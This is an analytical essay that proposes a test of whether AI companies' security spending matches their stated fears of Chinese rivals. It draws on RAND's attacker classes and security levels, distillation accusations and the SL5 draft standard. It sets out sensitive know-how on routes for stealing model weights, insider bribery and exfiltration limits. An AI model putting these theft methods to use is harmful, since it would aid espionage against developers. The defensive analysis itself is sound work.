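# Testing whether AI developers' security spending matches their stated fears of rivals

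## What the test compares and why it is made

Leading AI companies often justify building powerful models quickly by saying that if they held back, a dangerous rival, usually China, would get there first. This argument, the race rationale, has a consequence that outsiders can check, at least roughly. A lead lasts only as long as the rival cannot copy the work, so a company that believes this argument has a strong reason to pay to keep the rival from getting that work. The test compares the danger a company says it sees with what it gives up to guard against that danger.

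If a company's protection falls short of what the stated danger calls for, the company may not believe what it says. The shortfall could also mean that it cannot buy the protection at any price, has misjudged the thieves, or expects other people to bear most of the loss from a theft. Heavy spending needs the same scrutiny, since the company may only be guarding its profits.

### What a rival could take

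A trained AI model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. RAND, a US policy research organisation with a long history of national security work, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why thieves would want this file. It condenses all the computing power, data and engineering that went into training. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* put training costs at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief skips all of that and needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout of its network. Running the model costs an estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and it may be possible to work out the architecture from the weights. The defender's main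 advantage is the file's size. The most advanced models run to terabytes, and a transfer that large is easier to notice or block than the theft of a document.

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training better models, are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a companion RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies the term to methods from every stage of a model's development and use: network designs and ways of cleaning data before training, techniques that improve a model after its main training, and tricks that make a finished model run faster or answer better. Some fill tens of thousands of lines of code, while others take only a few sentences to explain, and the short ones can be the most valuable. The central mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is so short to describe that a similar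 idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Stolen weights give a thief one model that is ready to run, while a stolen training method improves every model the thief trains from then on, provided the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a roughly threefold gain each year. A rival that was one year behind and stole the latest methods could in principle train an equally good model on about a third of the hardware it would otherwise need.

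Distillation needs no break-in. It trains one model on the outputs of another, which copies abilities without taking the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The dispute is over distilling another company's model against its terms. In that announcement, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made a similar accusation the same month in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, which Mahmood described in written testimony to that committee.

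Both accusers sell the models in question, so they have an interest in the charge. Official support came in September 2026, when the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, issued an advisory on distillation with the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies named six Chinese companies and judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the practice, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

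Distillation complicates the test because securing the weights does not prevent it. Someone copying a model this way can use the same access as a paying customer. To keep copiers out, a company has to check who its customers are, turn some of them away, or show all of them less of the model's output. The cost is mostly lost sales.

### Who might take it

RAND sorted attackers into classes by skill and resources, up to the best-funded state operations. Each class can do everything the weaker ones can. Criminals generally want something to sell or hold for ransom. A competing company wants a better product, and its easiest method may be a legal one, hiring someone who knows the secret. States have large staffs and patience, and they can use spies, threats and physical force as well as hackers. Their successes are also hard to count. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said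 that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

An insider is an employee, contractor or supplier's worker who already has some authorised access. Insiders may act for themselves, but any of the outside attackers can also work through them by bribing or blackmailing staff or getting an agent hired. RAND's experts disagreed about much, especially what the most capable states can do, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. Insiders can also cause harm without intending to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count employees who say too much in conversation or in conference talks as a major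 risk.

The race rationale determines which of these attackers matters most for the test. A company that worried only about criminals could reasonably limit its security to stopping them. But a company that justifies its speed by pointing to China has named one of the most capable attackers in the world, so by its own reasoning it needs security that can withstand that attacker.

### Cheap talk and costly acts

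In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a formal way to infer people's preferences from their choices, which became known as revealed preference. Economists then explained demand by utility, a measure of satisfaction that nobody could observe directly. Samuelson started from purchases instead. If a shopper buys basket A when basket B was on offer for the same money or less, an economist can infer, without asking, that the shopper prefers A to B. More loosely, revealed preference is what people show they want, as opposed to what they say they want, when they make choices that require giving something up.

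Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make just as easily whether or not it is true. A costly act requires giving something up, such as money, staff time, speed or sales. For example, a cyclist can tell colleagues that thieves work the station every day without believing it. But a good lock costs £80, weighs two kilos and takes a minute to fasten, so carrying one every day is some evidence that the cyclist does believe it. Securing a £2,000 bicycle with a £10 cable is some evidence of the opposite, though an insurer might pay for a replacement, or the cyclist might not know how quickly bolt cutters go through a cable.

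A sincere company and an insincere one can publish the same warning about China, so the warning alone does not help anyone tell them apart. An action helps to the extent that a company without the stated fear would have been less likely to take it.

Security against a state qualifies as a costly act mainly because it would slow down a company that is in a race. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that state-proof security would slow research a lot, including research on safety. A former White House official cited in Mehta (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, says such security would require companies to cut systems off from outside networks and restrict what employees can see. For the highest levels of protection for algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add shielded facilities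 and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

Companies do take some costly actions. Constantin (2026) reported in November, in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, that OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring from US intelligence to counter state espionage. These hires are evidence that the companies are concerned, but fairly weak evidence of how concerned they are, because a few salaries are small compared with the cost of training a model. A delayed release or a cancelled product would be stronger evidence.

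### Where the argument came from

The best-known version of the charge comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He released a book-length manuscript, *Situational Awareness*, on 4 June 2024. In a chapter called "Lock Down the Labs", he argued that the leading American AI companies claimed to be building a decisive weapon but guarded it the way an ordinary startup guards its software.

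Aschenbrenner began with the AI companies' own statements. They said that they would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do knowledge work at or above the human level, by the end of the decade, and that American leadership in it would be decisive for national security. He argued that reported plans for $7 trillion of chip investment made sense only for people who believed this, and that every intelligence agency in the world would eventually make such a technology its first target. Yet he wrote that the companies measured their security against "random tech startups" when they should have measured it against "key national defense projects".

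He wanted algorithmic secrets protected first, because the companies were already developing the methods that AGI would depend on. He thought GPT-4's weights would have done China little good in 2024, but that the weights of a future AGI would be worth almost anything. Protecting those would take years of preparation, since it required new hardware and differently designed data centres. He estimated that methods improved by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, which agrees with RAND's later figure. He also guessed that US export controls on chips had raised Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold. On those numbers, a leak of one year's progress in methods would roughly cancel the effect of the export controls.

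Aschenbrenner's evidence was uneven. He read a published document as showing that the AI laboratory Google DeepMind had rated its own protection of model weights at level 0 on a scale that ran to 4. Much of the rest was what he had seen or heard. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, that there were hardly any background checks, and that researchers discussed their work at San Francisco parties. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed that China was downloading the labs' research every night. As a former employee, Aschenbrenner was better placed to describe one company than its competitors, and he did not measure what any of them spent on security.

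He did address the main objections. He answered the suggestion that ideas cannot be kept secret by saying that quantitative trading firms manage it, even though an hour's conversation could give away a firm's whole advantage. Probably only dozens of people at a company need the key details of any one breakthrough, so the company could vet and monitor them closely.

The more serious objection was that heavy security would slow American companies too much. Aschenbrenner called this a tragedy of the commons, in which each party acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. A company that accepts a 10% slowdown may lose ground to a domestic competitor that does not. But the country is still better off moving at 90% of full speed and keeping the results than moving at full speed and having everything stolen.

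This reply weakens any simple accusation of bad faith. A company could fully believe the race rationale and still spend too little on security, because the competitor that threatens it this year is another company nearby. Aschenbrenner also thought that no private company could reliably keep out a determined China without government help, so companies could not have fixed some of the shortfall he described on their own. He attributed the shortfall to "mental dissonance" and said that commercial interests took priority whenever companies faced a hard choice.

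Others made similar charges. Within the week, The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, had met insiders from several leading labs and judged security at some of them pitiful. *America's Superintelligence Project (2025)* drew on more than 100 interviews to study how the United States might build and secure superintelligence as a national project. It credited Aschenbrenner with bringing that idea into the mainstream.

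Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's forecast of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. That is a fair criticism of the forecast, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between words and spending, which tests whether a company acts on its stated beliefs, right or wrong. As of December 2026, former officials still accuse companies of failing to do so. They include Anne Neuberger, once a US deputy national security adviser, whose remarks to the Financial Times appear in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

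### The steps of the test

Turning the charge into a test takes eight steps:

1. Record what a company has said about its rivals, and turn the statements into predictions about how it would behave if it meant them.
2. Work out how much protection the stated threat would require, given what the attacker can do.
3. Estimate how much a company that feared theft would choose to spend, which may be less than full protection costs.
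4. Measure what the company has given up for security in money, staff, time and sales.
5. Check how well it protects its model weights.
6. Check its controls on insiders, including vetting, which means checks on a person's identity, history and ties before and during employment.
7. Read the known leaks, thefts and break-ins as evidence, allowing for those that nobody has detected or disclosed.
8. Decide what any shortfall shows about the company's beliefs, holding the innocent explanations and the charge of insincerity to the same standard.

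## Turning a company's statements about rivals into predictions

A company that says it must stay ahead of China could be worried about a security breach, imitation, losing a fair competition, or what the Chinese government would do with a powerful model however it got one. Only some of these worries would, on their own, be a reason to spend more on security. So the test has to begin with what the company actually said and what it would do if it believed it.

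### Recording a statement

A useful record has five entries: the speaker, the date, the audience, the exact claim and the rival.

A submission signed by a vice president on the company's behalf commits it more than an engineer's remark on a podcast. The date matters because positions change, and because nobody can blame a company for failing to act on a fear it had not yet expressed. The audience affects what a speaker leaves out. A paper for legislators will mostly discuss what legislators can do, so if it doesn't mention the company's own security measures, that is weak evidence about them.

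A company's exact wording needs the most care, because "our lead is shrinking" and "they will steal our model" lead to different predictions, but a summary would reduce both to "warns about China." The word "China" needs specifying too. It can mean the Communist Party, an intelligence service, the army or a commercial developer such as DeepSeek, and a company that fears only DeepSeek's engineers needs less protection than one that fears a spy agency. It also helps to note what the speaker wanted, since many of these statements accompany a request.

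### Four fears and what each predicts

Most statements about a rival express one or more of four fears.

A company that fears a rival will steal its model weights or algorithmic secrets should spend money guarding the weights, limit which insiders can access them, and vet those insiders.

If a company fears that a rival will copy its models by distilling them, we would expect it to check its customers and limit how much any one of them can extract.

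The fear of being caught is the fear that a rival will reach the same ability through its own work. The race rationale usually rests on this fear. We would expect a company that holds it to move quickly and to support export controls that keep advanced chips from the rival. On its face, the fear gives no reason to expect either high or low spending on security.

A company that fears misuse is worried about what the rival would do with a powerful model, such as run mass surveillance or attack power grids. This fear predicts all of the behaviour above, because the company has no reason to care how the rival got the model.

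### What the companies have said

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published on 14 May 2026, describes two ways the competition between the United States and China might go. It addresses American policymakers and names as rivals the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese developers under the party's control. Its most prominent fear is misuse. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers, that AI could remove that limit, and that the Chinese army could deploy a new AI capability within weeks. It also argues that if a Chinese developer had been first to build a model like Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks, the party could have used it against American infrastructure.

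The paper also expresses the fear of being caught up with, since it warns of a "neck-and-neck" contest and calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months. It expresses the fear of copying too, describing large-scale distillation by Chinese developers as "systematic industrial espionage". Its three recommendations are tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, and government help in exporting American AI.

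None of them concerns stolen weights. The paper is about the government's job, and guarding the weights is Anthropic's own, so the omission is less damning than it might seem. But the prediction still applies. If the party would turn a Mythos-class model on American infrastructure, it could do so with a stolen copy, so Anthropic's stated fear of misuse implies that it should be guarding its weights, whether or not it mentions them.

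On 13 March, OpenAI (2025) sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy its proposals for a national AI plan, signed by Christopher Lehane, its vice president of global affairs. The rival is again the Chinese Communist Party, "determined to overtake us by 2030", and the main fear is that China will catch up, since America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". OpenAI cited this fear when asking for federal law to override state AI laws, for the right to train on copyrighted material, and for help building data centres and power lines. If Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies lost their fair-use defence, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".

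OpenAI also raised the fear of theft, but less prominently. It listed stolen model weights among the dangers to American data centres in allied countries, and suggested weight security and staff security controls as conditions for operating them. It also asked the government to share classified intelligence about threats such as Chinese economic espionage. But it was lukewarm about government controls on weights, saying that these, "if any", should leave room for spreading American models abroad. The submission therefore supports a weaker prediction about security than Anthropic's paper does. OpenAI also proposed barring China and countries aligned with it from American AI systems altogether, which would be hard to do without checking customers.

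Google answered the same White House request on the same day. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) says that "we are in a global AI competition" and that America's lead "is not assured", but it barely identifies the rivals. It mentions China in a passage on patents, which warns that foreign holders of wrongly granted patents could block American work. Google wanted "balanced" export controls and complained that an existing rule burdened American cloud providers. The closest it comes to expressing a fear of copying is its objection to disclosure rules that would let competitors duplicate products. These statements express only a faint fear of being caught by rivals and identify no clear rival, so it would be unfair to expect spy-proof security from Google because of them.

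Meta is a difficult case because it concedes the danger of theft but argues for openness rather than tighter control. In a July 2024 post that Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway* quotes, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "our adversaries are great at espionage" and that stealing a model that fits on a thumb drive is "relatively easy". He added that most technology companies were doing little to make it harder. He argued that closing models would not keep China out, so it would mainly hurt American allies and smaller organisations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also published a piece that month. Pablo Chavez, a former Google Cloud policy executive, describes Altman's piece as favouring more control and Zuckerberg's as favouring open collaboration.

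Zuckerberg returned to the subject on 10 August 2026 in an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he wrote that a policy that delayed American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models get ahead. This is a strong form of the fear of being caught. But according to Axios, Meta was also opening the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and promising to open a version of a larger one. The technology newsletter Platformer adds that Zuckerberg wanted to keep export controls on chips and give distillation legal protection. A company that feared copying would be unlikely to ask for that protection. Meta may have more to gain than lose from distillation because it has struggled to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) observes.

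Whether Meta contradicts itself depends on what kind of lead it wants. Releasing weights helps rivals if the goal is to have the most capable models. Arbel and Tokson, whose argument against the race is discussed below, point out that DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama. But releasing weights helps America if the goal is for the world to build on American models, which is the kind of lead Meta's *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) describes when it refers to setting American open-source standards. Meta's statements therefore predict no weight security for its open models, though Zuckerberg's warning about espionage still applies to any model it keeps closed.

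The same rule applies to every other developer, including xAI. If a company has not made a dated statement that names a rival, critics have no stated fear to test and can say only whether its security is good or bad.

### Why a company in a race should fear theft

Much of the charge against the companies depends on getting from the fear of being caught to a prediction about security. The argument has five premises:

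1. The rival is pursuing the same ability.
2. Being ahead of the rival is valuable.
3. Most of that value depends on staying ahead for some time.
4. A theft would remove much of the lead.
5. Spending on security makes a theft less likely.

If a company accepts all five claims, its fear that rivals will catch up gives it a reason to spend money on security, even if it has never mentioned spies.

The first premise may be wrong about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, never mentions AGI and focuses on getting industry to use AI. Chinese developers are competing on other things, such as efficiency and adoption, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. But the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI, and Anthropic points to the tens of billions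 of dollars Beijing has put into AI and chips. The test does not have to settle this, because a company that is wrong about China would still want to protect itself against the threat it believes China poses.

It is harder to say whether a lead is worth much. Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026) that the competition has no finish line and that a temporary lead brings little benefit, because military technology has always spread to other countries able to build it. Anthropic also sees no finish line, but it thinks a long enough lead would give democracies time to set the rules for the technology. Both positions nonetheless make the value of a lead depend on how long it lasts, which is the third premise.

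Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, offer a way to put numbers on this. They describe contests with "momentum", in which each step ahead is worth more than the one before. In their illustration, an AI that is 5% better than the opponent's brings a 5% advantage, but one that is 10% better might bring 20%. Those two figures fit a payoff that grows with the square of the lead:

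V = L² ÷ 5

Here L is the lead and V is the advantage it brings, both in per cent. If a theft cuts a 10% lead to 5%, the advantage drops from 20% to 5%, so losing half the lead removes three-quarters of the advantage. A country that is only 2% ahead has an advantage of less than 1%, so it has little to lose. Goldstein and Salib used the model to argue that near-equals should cooperate instead of racing. It also implies that security is worth most to whoever is furthest ahead.

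*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), makes a similar point with a different argument. It argues that advocates of racing want a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological superiority to dominate everyone else. A lead of one level may not provide that. The leader might need to be at level 30 while its competitors are at level 15, in which case theft could erase a lead of fifteen levels rather than one.

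The weakest part of the prediction is how much of a developer's lead a theft would erase. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a competitor can always catch up by stealing the weights, but only if it has the skill to run and improve the model. It also needs chips. Anthropic treats talent, data and better methods as useless without computing power, and cites an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power in 2026 as Nvidia, the leading American chip designer. A thief that short of chips could run fewer copies of a stolen model and would be slow to train a successor, so after a single theft the original owner would start to pull ahead again.

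Anthropic cannot rely on this too heavily, though. According to the same paper, Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier partly through distillation, which usually produces a worse copy of a model than stealing its weights would. If distillation keeps a rival within months of the frontier, stolen weights should bring it closer. Anthropic also expects AI models to do more of the work of building their successors, so a stolen model would also help the thief develop later ones. And a rival with lasting access to a company's systems could steal each new model, which would keep the company's lead from growing much beyond the time between thefts.

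Developers lose some of their lead without any theft. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept quiet about how it worked. DeepSeek released a model of the same kind, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson think the release of o1 was the crucial leak, because it showed competitors that the approach worked. They concede that some leads have lasted for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that print the finest chip circuits. But those leads depend on factories and hands-on manufacturing skill, while advances in AI spread through papers, products and employees who change jobs. Security can preserve only the part of a lead that would not have leaked anyway, and nobody has a good measure of its size.

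Zuckerberg denied the last premise in 2024. If a determined state will get the weights whatever a company does, money spent on trying to stop it is wasted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum share some of his pessimism and doubt that the leading companies will be able to rule out theft by states any time soon. However, this view weakens the case for racing, because a rival that can always steal the weights would soon have every advance the company makes. Arbel and Tokson conclude that the faster America goes, the sooner China will have comparable systems. A company that believes theft is unstoppable could consistently publish its models, as Meta does with some of its own, or press the government for help with protection it cannot provide alone, but it could not consistently keep racing with ordinary security.

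The argument gives a company in a race a reason to spend money on security, but not an unlimited amount. It applies most strongly to a company that thinks it has a long lead, thinks that lead could decide something important, and has not given up on keeping spies out.

### The race story in Washington

Critics say companies make all these statements because talking about China gets them what they want. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, traces such talk to 2017, when the Chinese government announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users'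 data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors.

Companies used much the same story about China to support different requests. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, used it to argue for larger defence budgets and won large defence contracts in the same period. When California considered a bill in 2024 to require safety testing of powerful models, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz carried a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its 2025 submission, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal. It suggested that America would lose to China at once if its companies had to pay for training data, which Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* called "absurd". Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, who accused the companies of failing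 to act on their own fears, later started an investment fund based on the race. The fund now manages more than $1.5 billion, Transformer reports.

The companies have reasonable answers to some of this. OpenAI argued that American states can enforce their laws against American developers far more easily than against Chinese ones, so a heavy load of state rules would fall on the American side. That is true whatever OpenAI's motive. Anthropic supports its case for export controls by quoting executives at Chinese AI companies, who complain that a shortage of chips is holding them back. In its response to the White House's AI plan, Anthropic called for transparency standards for AI developers as well as strict export controls. It would be odd for a company to request such standards if it only wanted China as an excuse to escape regulation.

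Companies also disagree on policy, and have used the race to argue both for and against export controls. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology. Transformer accepts that some advocates are true believers. It also discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, but it still lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among those who spread the story.

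A statement can serve a company's interests and still be sincere. But the history shows that talking about China has often benefited companies, and a claim that benefits the company making it is even weaker evidence of belief than one that merely does it no harm. The history also suggests a competing prediction. If China is only a sales pitch, a company should bring it up when asking for money or freedom, and stay quiet where the same fear would work against its interests. OpenAI's submission fits this prediction only in part. Most of its requests would have helped OpenAI, but the security conditions it suggested for overseas data centres would have been a burden.

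### Fixing the predictions in advance

People can fit almost any budget to their story after the fact. If a company doubles its security team, its defenders will say that it takes China seriously, and its critics will say that it is protecting its profits. If the team stays the same size, the critics will call the company's warnings a bluff, and the defenders will reply that nobody can stop a state anyway. When both sides can explain every outcome, the comparison cannot change anyone's mind. Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering what they expect to find before they collect the data.

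Before looking at the spending, the person running the test should write down which fears the company has stated, what it should do in response and by when, and which excuses will count. The deadlines should reflect how long each measure takes. A company can tighten access to its weights or start vetting staff within a year of a statement, but new hardware and redesigned data centres take several years. The tester should not add excuses later. Publishing a model's weights is a fair excuse for not guarding them, and so is a documented request for government help that never came.

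These are reasonable conditions for failure. The last column lists behaviour that is weak evidence of the fear, because a company without the fear would probably do the same.

| Stated fear | What would count as failing | What a company might do anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | A year after the statement, many employees can still copy the best model's weights alone, and nobody has vetted them | Ordinary protection against criminals and competitors |
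| Copying | The company sells access in bulk without checking who is buying, or keeps serving accounts it has linked to the rival | Closing fraudulent accounts that cost it revenue |
| Being caught | It lobbies to sell the rival advanced chips, or leaves its most valuable methods easy to steal | Moving fast, which customers and investors also reward |
| Misuse | It blocks one route to its models and neglects another that the rival could easily use | Publishing warnings about the rival |

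Speed is the least informative item in the table. A company that fears China catching up would move quickly, but so would one that just wants to beat a domestic competitor. A fast release schedule is therefore almost no evidence of what a company thinks of China. Slow and expensive precautions are better evidence.

A company can also act on one stated fear but not another. If Anthropic cut off every account it traced to a Chinese distiller but let hundreds of unvetted employees copy its weights, it would pass the prediction based on its fear of copying and fail the one based on its fear of misuse. The pass should not offset the failure.

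## How much protection the stated threats would require

After a company names the rival it fears, the next step is to work out what stopping that rival would require. Later work on this question builds on RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials and senior security staff at leading AI companies.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorted attacks by the resources behind a single operation. Its definitions give rough upper limits on staff, time and money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint these definitions in their later study.

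| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget for the operation | Level that should stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person with some training, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers, or skilled groups on low-priority jobs | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| 3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | SL3 |
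| 4 | Leading state-backed groups and many foreign intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | SL4 |
| 5 | The most capable states, on the few targets they want most | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | SL5 |

The dollar figures understate what states can do, because they cover only the operation itself. A state already has hacking tools, legal cover and access to communication networks. RAND warns against judging an attack by what its tools would cost to buy, because a state can use them many times. Class 5 attackers also have expertise years ahead of anything public.

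Class 3 includes both criminal syndicates and disgruntled researchers. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate, but already has access to the building and the computers. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap.

The same government can appear in both of the bottom two rows. RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can run more than 100 class 4 operations a year, while class 5 covers only the handful it cares about most. So a company that names China as its rival could be expecting either class of operation, depending on how badly it thinks China wants its work.

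### What each security level adds

RAND designed a security level to match each class of attacker, and each level includes everything in the levels below it.

SL1 is roughly what a company gets by using modern cloud providers and commercial security products sensibly. Staff need more than a password to log in, access to sensitive files is limited, and new employees get basic training. RAND considers this too weak to stop any but the most trivial attackers.

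At SL2 a company applies ordinary security measures thoroughly. It keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, tracks every copy, guards its data centres and pays outsiders to test its defences. This protection still depends on the staff being trustworthy, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

SL3 does not make that assumption. The company lets fewer people access the weights, and they must use software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The company also runs a programme to detect insider threats, hires an elite outside team to attack its systems, and builds two independent layers of defence so that one failure does not expose the weights.

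A company at SL4 relies on hardware rather than software for its most important protections. Hardware restricts how fast data can leave the isolated system that stores the weights, and the chips keep the weights encrypted even while the model is running, a technique called confidential computing. The company occasionally tests its employees' integrity and vets its investors. It has four independent layers of defence, and its security team has the authority to refuse compromises that other departments want.

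SL5 adds near-total isolation. Except for the copies that serve customers, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, and nobody may approach them unsupervised. If a serious fault stops the service, engineers may not plug in an outside device to fix it. Hardware and software must come from the company itself or from an extremely reliable supplier. SL5 also requires eight independent layers of defence. RAND compares the required protection to what the US government gives its most sensitive Top Secret information.

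A company reaches a security level only if all its defences meet that level, since any one method of theft may be enough. RAND identified 38 ways of stealing weights in nine categories, which include network intrusion, bribery, physical entry and tampering with suppliers' products. A company with SL4 networks and SL2 controls on its staff has only SL2 protection against a bribed employee. RAND also notes that one forgotten, poorly guarded copy of the weights can make an otherwise excellent system ineffective.

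The levels also offer less protection than they seem to. RAND says that systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the matching attackers, but it does not give a probability. If "likely" means that each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and a state makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. RAND's wording is weaker still for an SL5 system, which "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most class 5 operations.

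RAND's experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each level above. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, including states, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a class 5 operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. Because the levels are the judgement of experts who disagreed, they are precise enough to show that a company is two levels short, but a dispute over half a level would not mean much.

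### Matching a stated fear to a level

A company that worries about criminals needs SL3, and so does one that worries about a commercial competitor, since RAND puts industrial espionage in the same class. SL3 is therefore a fair standard for a company that fears DeepSeek's engineers and nobody else in China. SL3 also limits how many answers a customer can collect through one account, which gives some protection against distillation.

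A company that expects the Chinese state to steal its work needs at least SL4. A government that can run more than 100 serious operations a year and has any interest in AI would almost certainly target some of the few companies that build the most capable models.

The case for SL5 depends on a stronger claim, which many versions of the race rationale contain. If a company says that AI will decide which country dominates the century, and that China's leaders know this, it implies that its models are among the few things China wants most, which are the targets of class 5 operations. China could also easily justify a $1 billion operation to obtain a finished model, since by Anthropic's account Beijing has already put tens of billions into AI and chips.

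China's spies may well give AI only ordinary priority, which would be a good reason for a company to settle for SL4. But if the company tells legislators that Beijing is in an all-out race for AGI, it can't consistently plan its security as though AI were an ordinary priority for Beijing.

A better objection is that the feared theft may involve a future model, as it did for Aschenbrenner, who thought GPT-4's weights would have been of little use to China. The company would then need SL5 by the time the dangerous model exists, and could reasonably have weaker security today.

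Under these rules, the statements already recorded require different levels of protection. Anthropic has argued that the Chinese Communist Party could have used a model like Mythos Preview against American infrastructure. Anthropic has already built that model, so its stated fear requires at least SL4 now, and SL5 if it thinks the party would make stealing such a model one of its top priorities. OpenAI described the party as "determined to overtake us by 2030," which comes close to saying that this is one of its top priorities, although OpenAI said less about theft. Google's 2025 statement identified no clear rival, so it supports no level above SL3. The weights of Meta's openly released models need no protection.

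### What SL5 would involve in practice

In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible". It tried to avoid recommending measures that would need new research, but some of the products on its list did not exist yet. It also thought companies would probably need help from the national security agencies.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort involving AI companies, chip suppliers, data centre operators and government specialists, has been working on the problem since March 2025. It published its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The draft adds to an existing catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and concentrates on whatever takes longest to build.

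The draft puts model development, training and internal use on a network with no outside connections. The weights sit within that network in smaller, more isolated areas called weight enclaves. Only tested and cryptographically signed programs may run in the enclaves, so researchers cannot run code interactively there, as they normally would. They can still run quick experiments elsewhere on the network, as long as the experiments do not access the weights directly.

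Model weights are so large that a physical limit on the enclave's outgoing connection would make them slow to steal. At 100 kilobytes a second, for example, a thief who had defeated every other defence would still need about 230 days to copy a two-terabyte model. The limit also restricts the company's own transfers, so each enclave must fit in one facility, and larger transfers between facilities have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.

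The buildings would follow an adapted version of the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling would form a continuous barrier with shielding against stray radio signals, and wireless devices would be banned. At least two authorised people would have to be present at all times. The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity, with stricter vetting at each higher level.

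The AI chips would also need to protect a model even if a thief controlled the computer around them or had physical access to the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues found that current commercial chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell generation relies on a separate processor for some of this protection, and chipmakers' security assumptions leave out physical attacks.

Some of the draft's open questions matter for the test because it would be unfair to blame a company for lacking a protection that nobody knows how to provide. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough without government involvement, and whether anyone can secure long-distance connections between enclaves against a state. It also calls for screening all incoming data for content designed to sabotage AI models, but acknowledges that no known method works reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

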